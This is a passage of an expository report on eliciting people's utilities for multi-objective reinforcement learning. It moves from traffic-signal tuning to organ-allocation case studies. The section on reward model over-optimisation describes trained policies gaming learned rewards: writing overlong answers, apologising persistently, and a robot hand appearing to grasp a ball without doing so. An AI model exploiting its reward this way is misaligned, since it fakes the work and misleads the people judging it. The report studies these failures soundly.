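If the questions come before training, the engineer compares outcome profiles, the program estimates the weights, and a single training run produces one policy. Linear utility makes this simple. At every step, the simulator outputs the new delay for cars and for trams, and the program multiplies each by its weight and uses the sum as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. Asking first suits cases where training is expensive and the person's priorities are unlikely to change. The next section describes a heart-transplant policy that Zilberstein and colleagues trained on elicited weights.

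Many developers skip the questions and set the weights by hand. They guess a reward function, train a policy, and adjust the guess until the policy behaves acceptably. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call this process semi-blind. The developer sees only the policies that the guessed weights produce, and doubling the weight on an objective may not double the result on that objective. In one of their examples, researchers trained a vehicle clutch controller on a hand-made reward and got acceptable results, but a later team tried several utility functions and found better policies. Elicited weights remove some of this guesswork, but the engineer still answers without knowing which trade-offs the junction allows.

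If the program computes a coverage set first, the engineer can see those trade-offs before choosing. Hayes and colleagues add that when someone's priorities change, the system can switch to another policy in the set without retraining. However, the program has to train many policies, most of which nobody will use. Computing the set first works best when there are few objectives or when several people will choose from the same set.

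The program can also alternate between training the policy and showing the person what it now does, updating its estimate of their utility function each time. This suits tasks where nobody can describe the possible results in advance, such as teaching a robot to walk, but the person has to be available throughout.

### Which policies belong in a coverage set?

Suppose the engineer has four policies, and each gives the same scores every day, from 0 to 10 with 10 the best:

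| Policy | Cars | Trams |
|---|---|---|
| Cars first | 9 | 2 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 |
| Trams first | 2 | 9 |
| Old timing | 4 | 4 |

For every possible policy, a *Pareto coverage set* contains one that is at least as good on every objective. The set can leave out the old timing, because the balanced policy beats it for both cars and trams, but it must include the other three, since each could be the favourite of someone who wants higher scores.

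A *convex coverage set* only has to contain a best policy for every linear utility. With weight w on cars, the cars-first policy has utility 2 + 7w, the trams-first policy 9 − 7w, and the balanced policy 5. The cars-first policy is best when w is above 0.5 and the trams-first policy when it is below. At 0.5 both have utility 5.5, which is still higher than the balanced policy's, so the convex coverage set needs only those two.

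If an engineer's utility is the lower of the two scores, the balanced policy has a utility of 5 and the other two have a utility of 2. The program could do better by tossing a coin each morning to choose between cars first and trams first. The average scores would then be 5.5 and 5.5, better than the balanced policy on both objectives. Zintgraf and colleagues rely on the general result that mixtures of the policies in a convex coverage set are typically enough to build a Pareto coverage set. This saves a great deal of computing because, if a problem has finitely many situations and actions, some finite list of policies without any randomness is a convex coverage set, while the Pareto set may contain infinitely many mixtures.

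The engineer may object to the coin, though. Every single day, either car drivers or tram passengers get a score of 2.

### Average results or each day's results

A more extreme policy makes the disagreement plainer. It gives (10, 0) on half of all days and (0, 10) on the other half, and the engineer's utility is again the smaller entry. There are two ways to score it:

utility of the average result = min(5, 5) = 5

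average utility of the results = ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0.

Researchers call the first measure *scalarised expected returns* and the second *expected scalarised returns*. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) described the first, the utility of averages, as standard in the literature but not the only option. The two measures are equal when the utility is linear. For example, if cars and trams each have a weight of 0.5, both give 5.

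*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of when each measure fits. The utility of averages fits a company that processes large numbers of videos every day, because the company cares about its average power use and speed. A patient goes through a treatment once and never experiences the average outcome, so the average utility is appropriate.

The questions have to describe what the utility function will score during training. To maximise the utility of averages, the program should ask the engineer to compare long-run averages. To maximise average utility, it should ask about the results of single days, and a ranking of those results is not enough, as explained earlier. An engineer who accepts an average profile of (5.5, 5.5) has not agreed to a coin toss between (9, 2) and (2, 9). Zintgraf and colleagues define a policy's value as its average result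 on each objective, so their questions fit the utility of averages.

Training is also harder when utility is nonlinear and applies to whole days. The smaller of two daily totals is not the sum of the smaller entries at each step, so the program can't reward each step by its own utility, as it does with weights. The policy must also keep track of what has happened earlier in the day, because whether trams should get the next green phase depends on how well they have been served so far.

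Mertens and colleagues add a third possibility, in which utility applies to each step. Many light bumps to a car don't add up to one hard crash, so the harm from each impact has to be calculated before the harms are added. They argue that one problem may need all three measures. In their example, three employees rotate between tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. A large dose in one day, the total over a month and the long-run average can each do harm, and in their calculations the best schedule depended on which of these the program considered. An elicitation program for such a workplace would need separate questions about daily doses, monthly totals and long-run averages.

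### What an error in the utility function costs

Let u be the engineer's true utility function and û the learned one, on the same scale. Suppose they differ by at most ε on every outcome profile that some policy can achieve. Let a be the profile that is truly best for the engineer, and b the one the program picks because û is highest there. Then

u(b) ≥ û(b) − ε ≥ û(a) − ε ≥ u(a) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle one holds because the program chose b. The regret is therefore at most 2ε. It is largest when the program underestimates the best policy and overestimates its rival. If ε is 0.05, profiles with true utilities of 0.80 and 0.70 can both be estimated at 0.75, and the program may pick the worse one, for a regret of 0.10.

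In the earlier example of halving the range of one weight, five correct answers left a range 1/32 wide, so its midpoint is at most 1/64 from the true weight. Since the scores for cars and trams run from 0 to 1, the learned utility is also off by at most 1/64, and the chosen policy loses at most 1/32, or about 0.03. If the engineer got the first answer wrong, the estimated weight was off by about 0.22, and the bound on the loss rises to about 0.43.

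If training falls short of the best possible learned utility, the shortfall adds to the 2ε. The bound also covers average utility, as long as the error is at most ε for every day's result. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a reward function in perfect agreement with a person's preferences leads to that person's best policy, which is the special case with no error.

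### When training goes beyond the questions

The requirement that the error be small on every achievable outcome is difficult to meet, because the engineer's answers are evidence only about outcomes similar to those in the questions.

Suppose the engineer compared settings with tram delays between 20 and 35 seconds, and a linear utility with a weight of 0.4 on cars fits those answers to within 1 unit. Training then produces a policy that makes trams wait whenever car traffic is heavy, which delays cars by 10 seconds and trams by 38. Its learned utility is −26.8, better than the −28 of setting A. But if tram passengers start to miss their connections at 36 seconds, the true utility may be −60. The error would then be 33 units, so the bound calculated from an error of 1 would no longer apply.

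The learned utility function overestimates some unfamiliar policies and underestimates others. Training looks for the policy with the highest estimate, so it tends to find one that is overestimated. Researchers call the result *over-optimisation*, in which the learned utility keeps rising while the true utility levels off or falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

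Developers of language models had often seen this happen, but measuring it would have taken huge numbers of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large reward model, the "gold" model. They trained smaller reward models on about 90,000 of its choices between pairs of responses. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked the gold model's score. One of their optimisation methods, *best-of-n*, generates n responses and keeps the one the small reward model scores highest.

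They measured how far each optimised policy had moved from the original one by the Kullback–Leibler divergence K, which is 0 when the two behave identically. For best-of-n, K = ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 responses. Writing d for √K, the change in the gold score closely followed

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score is highest at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance the formula gives zero, so the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with a logarithm in place of the last d.

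Gao and colleagues think the true reward falls mainly because the reward model becomes unreliable on responses unlike those in its training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than anyone wants. Ordinary noise in the learned reward cannot explain the fall. If the true rewards and the errors both follow bell curves with the same spread, only half of any apparent gain is real, but the true reward still rises with the learned reward.

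More comparisons and larger reward models both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A traffic engineer's utility function depends on a few numbers rather than a text, so it should need far fewer comparisons. A penalty for moving away from the original policy had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score at a given distance from that policy, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings.

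Their paper gave no clear rule for how the safe amount of optimisation grows with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the largest achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K).

The first limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the program has no information about the rest. It can do no better than pick the best response it knows about, and the expected maximum of many draws from a bell curve grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. The formula also indicates when to stop. K should grow in line with ln M, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more divergence.

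Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gain depends on M, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons supplied by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. For the smallest model they trained, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, while growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. The pattern held when random errors changed about a third of the labels. But the theory assumes that the pairs are fixed in advance, so it does not cover programs that choose each question based on earlier answers.

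One remedy is to ask the person more questions during training, since these can cover outcomes that the policy has started to reach. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank over successive rounds of new comparisons and training, but the improvement levelled off after three rounds and over-optimisation never disappeared completely. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, although it limited how far the policy could be optimised.

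A program can also allow for uncertainty in its utility estimates. A Gaussian process gives a large standard deviation for unfamiliar outcomes, and the program can subtract a multiple of that deviation from the estimated utility before comparing policies. For neural networks, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses several reward models instead of one, so that disagreement between them can indicate an unreliable estimate.

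A policy can over-optimise its reward model in ways that nobody would think to ask about. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, so the policy apologised persistently and training collapsed. To catch such failures, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the finished system on fresh human judgements. The traffic engineer can do this with little effort by comparing the trained policy's results with those of a familiar setting before anyone installs the policy.

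Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues used a model in place of human judges, as did the experiment on repeated rounds. These experiments measure how far a learned reward departs from the judge's answers. If the answers are faulty (see the previous section), the policy can exploit those faults too. For example, Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

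### Training on comparisons of behaviour

So far the engineer has compared lists of numbers. For many tasks no such list exists, and the person has to judge the behaviour itself. Paul Christiano and colleagues published an influential method for this in 2017, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. It alternates between asking and training:

1. The program records short clips of what the current policy does.
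2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one.
3. The program fits a reward function whose totals for the clips predict the person's choices through the Bradley–Terry formula.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to collect as much of this reward as possible, and the process repeats.

RLHF applies the same idea to language models, with a whole response in place of a clip. Developers have used it to train models that summarise texts, answer questions and act as general assistants.

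Nobody has to name the objectives in advance, but the reward function combines them into one number. If the person later decides that safety matters more than speed, they cannot simply change a weight. Several recent methods are designed to learn a separate reward for each objective from comparisons.

Mu and colleagues state the weight of each objective when they ask which of two clips is better. For a storage battery, cost might count for 70% and battery life for 30%. Their program learns one reward per objective and trains a single policy that takes the weights as an input, so an operator can change priorities without retraining.

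Mu and colleagues tested Pb-MORL on three standard benchmark tasks, a simulated battery and a simulated motorway. All the answers came from a program that calculated the true weighted reward without error. On the battery and motorway tasks, Pb-MORL achieved higher average utility over all weights than the same algorithm trained on the true rewards. The learned reward was probably easier to train on, since it can't be more accurate than the true one. Mu and colleagues suggest that on the motorway the true reward encouraged aggressive driving early on, and that training was slow to correct this.

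Each round of questions required 3,000 answers, for 300 pairs of clips under each of 10 weightings, which is far too many for one person. The questions also don't suit someone who doesn't know their own weights, who must imagine having the stated priorities and still choose the policy's weights at the end. Pb-MORL therefore removes the need to design a reward function, but another method has to elicit the weights.

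In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) have several teachers with conflicting priorities compare pairs of clips. The program fits a separate reward model to each teacher's answers and trains a group of policies, each with a different balance between the teachers. It keeps asking questions as the policies improve, and recalculates the rewards for all its stored experience after every update. LEMUR thus alternates questions with training and produces a kind of coverage set, a set of policies to choose from. A single person could use it by judging some pairs only on speed and others only on comfort.

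The main tests used simulated teachers on four tasks: landing a spacecraft, making two kinds of robot run or hop, and closing a drawer with a robot arm. Each question specified a weighting close to the teacher's own, although a version with plain comparisons also found good compromises. LEMUR came closer than the other methods to the results of training on the true rewards. Pooling the conflicting answers into a single reward model led to almost no progress. The tests normally used 3,900 questions per teacher, but 260 were enough to train adequate policies on the running task.

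Adikari and colleagues also answered questions themselves. One teacher was told to prefer fast running and the other to prefer calm, low-effort movement. Each compared 200 pairs of video clips in less than 30 minutes. Training on each teacher's answers alone produced long, bounding strides in one case and a low crouch in the other, while LEMUR produced a policy in between. The experiment shows that the method can work with a realistic number of human answers, at least from people who know the system well, but it did not measure how closely the policies matched what independent users would want.

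*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a person compares two clips and gives one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. The person does not give weights or judge each objective separately. Earlier methods usually discarded pairs that a person could not compare, but this method treats "incomparable" as evidence that the objectives conflict.

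Their model uses the difference in utility on each objective. A large total difference in one direction makes a clear preference likely, and a wide spread among the differences makes "incomparable" likely. Suppose one clip is 3 units better on speed and 3 units worse on safety. The differences add up to zero, as they would for two identical clips, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives the same prediction for both pairs. With one plausible choice of settings, their model gives the conflicting pair a 64% chance of being called "incomparable" and a 21% chance of being called "equally good". For the identical pair, the chances are 17% and 48%.

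The paper proves what the program can learn from such answers, assuming the number of objectives is known and utility is linear in known features of the behaviour. The program can always recover the total across all objectives, so it can find the best policy for equal weights. With two objectives, it can also recover the separate rewards, but not which is which or how strongly they conflict. Every policy that is best for some weighting of the learned rewards is also best for some weighting of the true ones, but the program may miss part of the true range of trade-offs.

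With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of rewards fit the person's answers equally well, no matter how many answers they give. With exactly three, the program can still guarantee nearly Pareto-optimal policies, but the guarantee weakens as the weights become more unequal. Drago and colleagues describe their guarantees for more than three objectives as vacuous. Fitting the model is also harder with more than one objective because a standard search can get stuck on a wrong solution, which cannot happen with the Laplace approximation described earlier. These results are mathematical and are illustrated in a small simulated grid world, not tested on people.

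## Where have elicited utilities been used in real decisions?

Elicited utilities are in regular use in two areas. Health agencies have long assigned numerical values to states of illness by asking members of the public to choose between them. In the United States, donor lungs are allocated using a score whose weights came partly from a public exercise in comparing priorities. In the other cases below, people answered questions about a real problem, but nobody reports having acted on the result.

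| Decision | Who answered | What came of the answers | In service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals in Amsterdam | 2 city experts | A favourite setting for each expert | Not reported |
| Product settings at Instagram | 1 engineer | A model of the engineer's choices | Not reported |
| Intensive-care beds in the UK | 193 online workers | A recommended policy for each person | No |
| US heart transplants | 26 people from academic communities | A policy trained on their average weights | No, simulation only |
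| US lung transplants | Anyone who wished to take part | Weights in the allocation score | Yes, since 2023, with later changes |
| Kidney exchange | 289 online workers | Weights for breaking ties | No, simulation only |
| Value of health states | Samples of the general public | Values for quality of life | Yes |

### Traffic signals in Amsterdam

Zintgraf and colleagues worked with the city of Amsterdam on one of its busiest traffic areas. They simulated two hours of rush hour ten times for each of 256 signal settings and compared the results on 11 measures of delay and queue length. Because 181 of the settings were worse all round than others, the program could drop them without asking anyone any questions, leaving 75.

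Two experts from the municipality then looked for the best of the 75, once by pairwise comparison and once by ranking. They could stop as soon as they were satisfied.

| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Method used first | Pairwise | Ranking |
| Pairwise queries | 22, in 4 min 6 s | 20, in 2 min 37 s |
| Ranking queries | 8, in 1 min 43 s | 12, in 6 min 14 s |

Both experts ended up with the same setting when they ranked, but with two different ones when they made pairwise comparisons. So at least one expert must have reached different favourites by the two methods, a few minutes apart.

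The agreement is only weak evidence in favour of ranking, because just two experts took part and nobody knows their true utilities, so neither answer can be checked. The settings they chose may also have been almost equally good. The program may have steered them too, since it began by assuming that all 11 objectives mattered equally, and a session of 8 or 12 queries gives an expert fewer chances to correct that assumption than one of 20. We also can't tell from the times which method is quicker, because each expert spent longer on whichever came first.

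The experts called the tool useful and preferred ranking because it made settings easier to compare. Zintgraf and colleagues don't report that the city installed the chosen setting. The clearest practical gain may be that the two experts could each search 75 settings in less than ten minutes, when testing and comparing them all by hand was nearly impossible.

### Product decisions at Facebook

Internet companies face a similar problem when they test product changes. An experiment measures how each version affects several metrics, and someone has to decide which mix of results is best. In *Preference Learning for Real-World Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Lin, Obeng and Bakshy (2020) studied one machine learning engineer at Instagram who often made such decisions.

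The engineer first compared randomly chosen results from four past experiments, each with five metrics. A linear utility and a Gaussian process both predicted 90% of the answers when the researchers held out one answer at a time. But the engineer said many options were so poor that nobody would ever have to choose between them.

Lin and colleagues therefore used the first round of answers to generate results that were achievable and close to the best. The engineer then compared 119 pairs of these. The linear model now predicted 82% of the answers and the Gaussian process 87%. The difference is about six answers from one person, which is weak evidence that the engineer's utility was curved.

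Lin and colleagues also trained models on one set of pairs and tested them on the other. Models trained on the random pairs did only slightly better than chance on the near-optimal ones, while models trained on the near-optimal pairs did much better than chance on the random ones. A 90% success rate on easy questions was therefore a poor guide to how well a model would predict the close decisions that the engineer's job required. Lin and colleagues report no product launch that relied on the models.

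### Intensive-care beds

A hospital with more Covid-19 patients than intensive-care beds needs a rule for who gets the next free bed. Johnston and colleagues generated 25 such rules at random. Each rule scored patients by their age and how many days they had waited, and gave the beds to the highest scorers.

They then simulated what would have happened under each rule in the United Kingdom between April and July 2020. Participants saw 14 figures per rule: the total life-years saved, the overall chance of survival, and the chances of surviving and of getting a bed in each of six age groups. The program also used two measures of inequality between age groups that participants did not see.

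The researchers recruited 250 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 193 after removing repeat attempts and careless answers. About half said they worked in healthcare. The researchers asked every participant to imagine being a healthcare professional in May 2020, helping to write a hospital's guidelines.

Each participant answered two sets of ten questions, one chosen by the robust method described earlier and the other chosen at random. The order of the sets varied between participants, and three unrelated puzzles separated them. From each set of answers, the program recommended the rule with the highest guaranteed utility. The final question showed the two recommended rules side by side.

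| Final answer | People | Share of all 193 | Share of the 155 with a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the rule from the robust questions | 94 | 49% | 61% |
| Preferred the rule from the random questions | 61 | 32% | 39% |
| Indifferent, or both rules were the same | 38 | 20% | – |

Johnston and colleagues summarise this as the robust method doing 21% better. The figure is the gap in percentage points between 94 of the 155 people (61%) and the other 61 (39%). It does not mean that utility rose by 21%, or that 21% more people got their favourite rule. If everyone had chosen at random in the final question, a gap this large would have been unlikely (p < 0.01).

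The true advantage may be somewhat larger, because the final answers contain errors too. If people gave the wrong answer 15% of the time, independently of which rule was better for them, an observed split of 61 to 39 would mean a true split of about 65 to 35. But the whole session took 6.5 minutes on average, which leaves less than 19 seconds for each of the 21 comparisons. Each comparison involved 28 figures, so many participants must have looked at only a few of them.

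The study did not test whether people needed individual recommendations. Johnston and colleagues argue that they did, because 128 of the 193 participants gave a series of ten answers that nobody else gave. But ten questions with three possible answers each allow 59,049 different series, so people with identical tastes and ordinary error rates would also produce many unique ones. A few rules were popular with many participants, and comparing the individual recommendations with the most popular rule would have helped show whether they were needed.

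No hospital used the results. Johnston and colleagues suggest treating such a recommendation as a starting point for further work on the policy, since the simulation could not include every consideration. The only patient information it included was age and waiting time.

### Heart transplants in simulation

In the bed study, each person got a recommendation from a fixed list. Zilberstein and colleagues instead used what people told them to train a new policy for allocating donor hearts in the United States. The current US rules sort patients into 68 tiers by medical urgency, blood type and distance, then by waiting time within each tier.

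Respondents compared imaginary results for the whole system, with six objectives. They could also answer "too close to call". The researchers shared the survey with members of academic communities. Twenty-six people finished it, 14 of them with doctorates, and another 22 gave up, after about eight questions on average. Those who finished answered about 40 questions, although one needed only 17 and another 74. Their average weights were:

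| Objective | Average weight | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Survival for a year on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Share of patients who get a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate for patients with biological disadvantages | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplant rate for patients from poor communities | 0.09 | 0.08 |
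| Distance the heart travels | 0.04 | 0.04 |

(The biological disadvantages are blood type O and a high level of antibodies, both of which make a suitable heart harder to find.)

To check the weights, the researchers asked each respondent ten more questions, chosen at random. The fitted linear utility predicted 75.8% of these answers exactly, or 80.0% without the "too close to call" answers. The figure rose to 91.2% under a generous standard that excused errors when the two options differed by no more than 0.1 in estimated utility. Nobody answered the same question twice, so we can't tell how many misses came from flaws in the model and how many from respondents' mistakes.

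Half of the respondents had explained some of their choices in writing. Zilberstein and colleagues gave three language models these explanations and the earlier answers, and asked them to predict the ten extra answers. Without the fitted weights, the best model got 73.1% right. With them, the best got 79.2%, compared with 82.3% for the linear utility. The last two figures differ by only four of the 130 answers, which came from 13 people. One of the three models had just 7 billion parameters, so a stronger one might do better. Still, the written explanations did not help these models.

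The researchers averaged the 26 sets of weights and trained a policy to maximise the resulting utility. They trained it on records from January to March 2019 and tested it on the patients and donor hearts that arrived from April to December. The table compares it with current US policy, with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most life-years, and with the best possible allocation by someone who knew the future:

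| | Current policy | Most life-years | Trained policy | Perfect hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Waiting-list survival | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, poor communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, biological disadvantages | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
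| Miles travelled | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Elicited utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of hindsight utility | 66% | 92% | 95% | 100% |

The trained policy reached 95% of the utility of perfect hindsight, compared with 66% for current policy. The simple rule ignores five of the six objectives, and a hospital administrator could have adopted it without asking anyone about their preferences, but it still reached 92%. Its gain over current policy was 0.122, compared with 0.133 for the trained policy.

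The elicited weights affected the choice between the simple rule and the trained policy. The trained policy yielded about a tenth of a life-year less per heart than the simple rule, but it raised the transplant rate by 5.4 percentage points for patients from poor communities and by 3.3 points for those with biological disadvantages. The average respondent would prefer the trained policy, but someone who cared only about life-years would choose the simple rule. The weights hardly matter when comparing the trained policy with current policy, because the trained policy is better on every objective except travel. Almost anyone would prefer it unless they put a very heavy weight on distance.

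The weight on waiting-list survival was the second largest but had almost no influence. Respondents saw survival rates from 50% to 100%, whereas the rates under the four simulated policies differed by only 0.3 points.

The percentages of hindsight utility also need care, because they depend on the arbitrary zero of the utility scale. Adding 0.1 to every utility would turn 66%, 92% and 95% into 72%, 94% and 96%. The simple rule closes 77% of the utility gap between current policy and perfect hindsight, and the trained policy closes 84%. These two figures don't depend on the zero.

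The life-years raise a more serious doubt because they come from a statistical model. Nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived with a heart that went to someone else. Both alternative policies use such predictions to select patients. If the simulator scores the policies with the same model, as it seems to, they will look best where the model is too optimistic, which is the over-optimisation problem from the previous section. The increase from 4.5 to about 10 life-years per heart, which accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the improvement in utility, may therefore be overstated.

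### Importance comparisons in US organ rules

The heart policy exists only in simulation, but a cruder form of elicitation has already helped shape the rules for lungs. Since 2023, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US allocation policy, has ranked lung candidates by a points score. It calls this approach *continuous distribution* because a patient's place depends on their total score rather than a tier. Expected survival on the waiting list originally counted for 25 of the 100 points, so a patient rated 0.8 on it received 20 points.

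To help set such weights, OPTN used the *analytic hierarchy process*, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty published in 1977. Anyone could take part. According to the official description that Zilberstein and colleagues reproduce, participants compared pairs of attributes, such as blood type and distance, and chose which was more important for prioritising a patient, all else being equal.

In Saaty's method, people also state how much more important one attribute is than another, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. Suppose someone considers survival twice as important as blood type, blood type twice as important as distance, and survival four times as important as distance. The weights must then be in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, or 57%, 29% and 14%. If the third answer had been "six times", no weights would fit all three answers, and the method would calculate compromise weights and a measure of how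 inconsistent the answers were.

This differs from the methods in the rest of the report in two ways. People give numbers and not just an order, and they compare attributes in the abstract. The second is the bigger weakness. Whether distance matters more than blood type surely depends on whether the distances differ by 20 miles or 2,000, and a participant who has to guess the range may guess differently from the committee that later applies the weight. (Zilberstein and colleagues have a further objection, which is that people should judge the results of a policy and leave the scoring rule to a computer.)

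The weights later changed. In October 2025, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, reported a rise in lungs allocated out of sequence, that is, to someone other than the next patient on the list. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* notes that the rise correlated with the introduction of the new score, though this does not prove that the score caused it.

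OPTN's board changed the score by emergency action on 20 November 2025, after a directive from HRSA. OPTN said the change was meant to shorten the median journey and reduce the number of different transplant programmes near the top of each list, so that staff would have less reason to skip patients. HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* lists the new weights. Placement efficiency, which covers travel, rose from 10% to 15%, and the other weights fell in proportion, with waiting-list survival going from 25% to about 23.6%.

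The Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes* reports that OPTN's lung committee unanimously opposed the change, fearing that more of the sickest patients would die while waiting. It also reports that the board acted before the usual public comment period. The change was still awaiting implementation in February 2026 (OPTN, 2026). It has since taken effect, while formal public comment continues.

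Elicited weights were thus one input among several, and officials overrode part of the result when the system ran into logistical problems. Respondents in the heart study cared least about logistics. The two sets of weights are not directly comparable, since one applies to patients' attributes and the other to the results of a whole policy. But people who have never had to place an organ within a few hours may well underestimate the problems that distance causes.

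Proposals to extend continuous distribution to hearts and kidneys have stalled. In 2025 HRSA had OPTN suspend all new policy work on the approach so that OPTN could focus on out-of-sequence allocation (HRSA, *Modernization in Action*). Members of the heart committee objected strongly when they discussed the decision in July 2025 (OPTN, 2025, meeting minutes). They argued that heart patients need transplants more urgently and face a higher risk of death than candidates for other organs, that years of work could go out of date, and that remedies designed for kidneys might not suit hearts.

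Current practice also often departs from the written rules for hearts. According to the minutes, more than 60% of adult patients in the most urgent category, and more than half of those in the second, were there because their doctors had requested an exception. Any elicited policy would need a way to handle such requests, or doctors would soon work around it.

In a memo that summer, HRSA (2025) said it expected the work to resume once resources allowed. The pause was to last until OPTN had dealt with out-of-sequence allocation. Three draft proposals on that problem were still under review in January 2026, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026). In October 2026, Zilberstein and colleagues still described continuous distribution for hearts as under consideration.

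### Breaking ties in kidney exchange

A kidney exchange helps patients who have a willing living donor, such as a relative, who is not a match. It looks for groups of these patient-donor pairs who can swap donors, and a computer finds the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Often several sets tie, and the exchange needs a way to choose between them.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked the public how to break these ties. They first asked 100 online workers which facts about a patient an allocation policy should and should not consider. The workers named age most often as a legitimate factor (80 mentions for, 10 against), though the instructions had given it as an example. Health-related behaviour such as drinking came next, followed by general health.

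A second group of 289 workers then chose between imaginary patients who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Each worker compared all 28 pairs of the eight possible patients. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94% of comparisons. The healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank won 56%, ahead of the 30-year-old heavy drinker with a history of cancer, at 44%.

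Freedman and colleagues turned the answers into a weight for each kind of patient and simulated an exchange. The weights never reduced the number of transplants, because the simulation used them only to break ties between solutions with equally many transplants. They still had a considerable effect on pairs whose blood types are hard to match, such as a patient with type O and a donor with type A. The exchange can't serve all such pairs, so the tie-break largely determines who is left out.

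The exact weights mattered little as long as the order of the eight profiles stayed the same, as one would expect for a tie-break. When two solutions differ only in which of two patients receives a kidney, the choice depends on which patient has higher priority, not on how much higher. This is one of the few applications where a ranking alone is nearly enough.

Freedman and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and say that a real exchange would have to consult doctors, policymakers and patients. Their point of comparison is existing exchanges, which already use weights. Committees often set these weights ad hoc, in a way that outsiders find hard to follow.

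### Asking a language model instead

Asking a language model such questions would be cheaper than asking hundreds of people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people who had answered the same kidney questions in earlier studies, including the one by Freedman and colleagues.

The models mostly agreed with people on easy cases but often weighed the attributes differently. People generally put age before drinking habits, while many models did the reverse. Two versions of DeepSeek chose the younger patient whatever the other facts were.

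One test also let people and models express indecision by choosing to flip a coin. People chose this option across nearly all the scenarios, but the models rarely did, and rewording it (for example, as "I need more information") changed little. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin more often than the other models, though still much less often than people.

Even without the coin, the models' answers varied less than people's. People chose against the majority 17% of the time, and the models between 0.2% and 6% of the time. This second comparison is less informative because it is between many people and one model answering repeatedly. A single person with settled views would also give nearly the same answer every time. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital using such a system would consult one model repeatedly, so its lack of variety would matter in practice.

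Training on people's decisions helped only partly. The researchers fine-tuned four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, in which flipping a coin was an option. The best model predicted 66% of new decisions, up from 45%, but it did no better than a simple neural network trained on the same data. The fine-tuned models started to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had not.

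The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. A model that never signals indecision has the same drawback for elicitation as a program that discards ties, because its answers don't show which choices are close or hard.

### The value of health states

Elicited utilities have been used longest in deciding which medical treatments a public health system will pay for. To compare a drug that relieves pain with one that extends life, health economists need a number for how good or bad it is to live in a given state of health. They set full health at 1 and death at 0.

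Many of them use the *time trade-off*, which resembles the standard gamble but varies time instead of probability. The interviewer offers a choice between ten years in some state of ill health and a shorter period in full health, and adjusts the shorter period until the person has no preference. If that happens at seven years, the state has a value of 7/10 = 0.7. A treatment that raises someone from 0.7 to 0.9 for five years gains 5 × 0.2 = 1 *quality-adjusted life-year*, the unit agencies use to compare treatments.

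Researchers at the University of York used this method in 1993 to interview about 3,000 members of the British public. The respondents valued only a few dozen of the 243 states that can be described by the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, with three levels for each. In 1997, the economist Paul Dolan used their answers to estimate values for all 243 states. His formula subtracts a fixed amount for each problem, much like a linear utility, and a further amount if any problem is severe.

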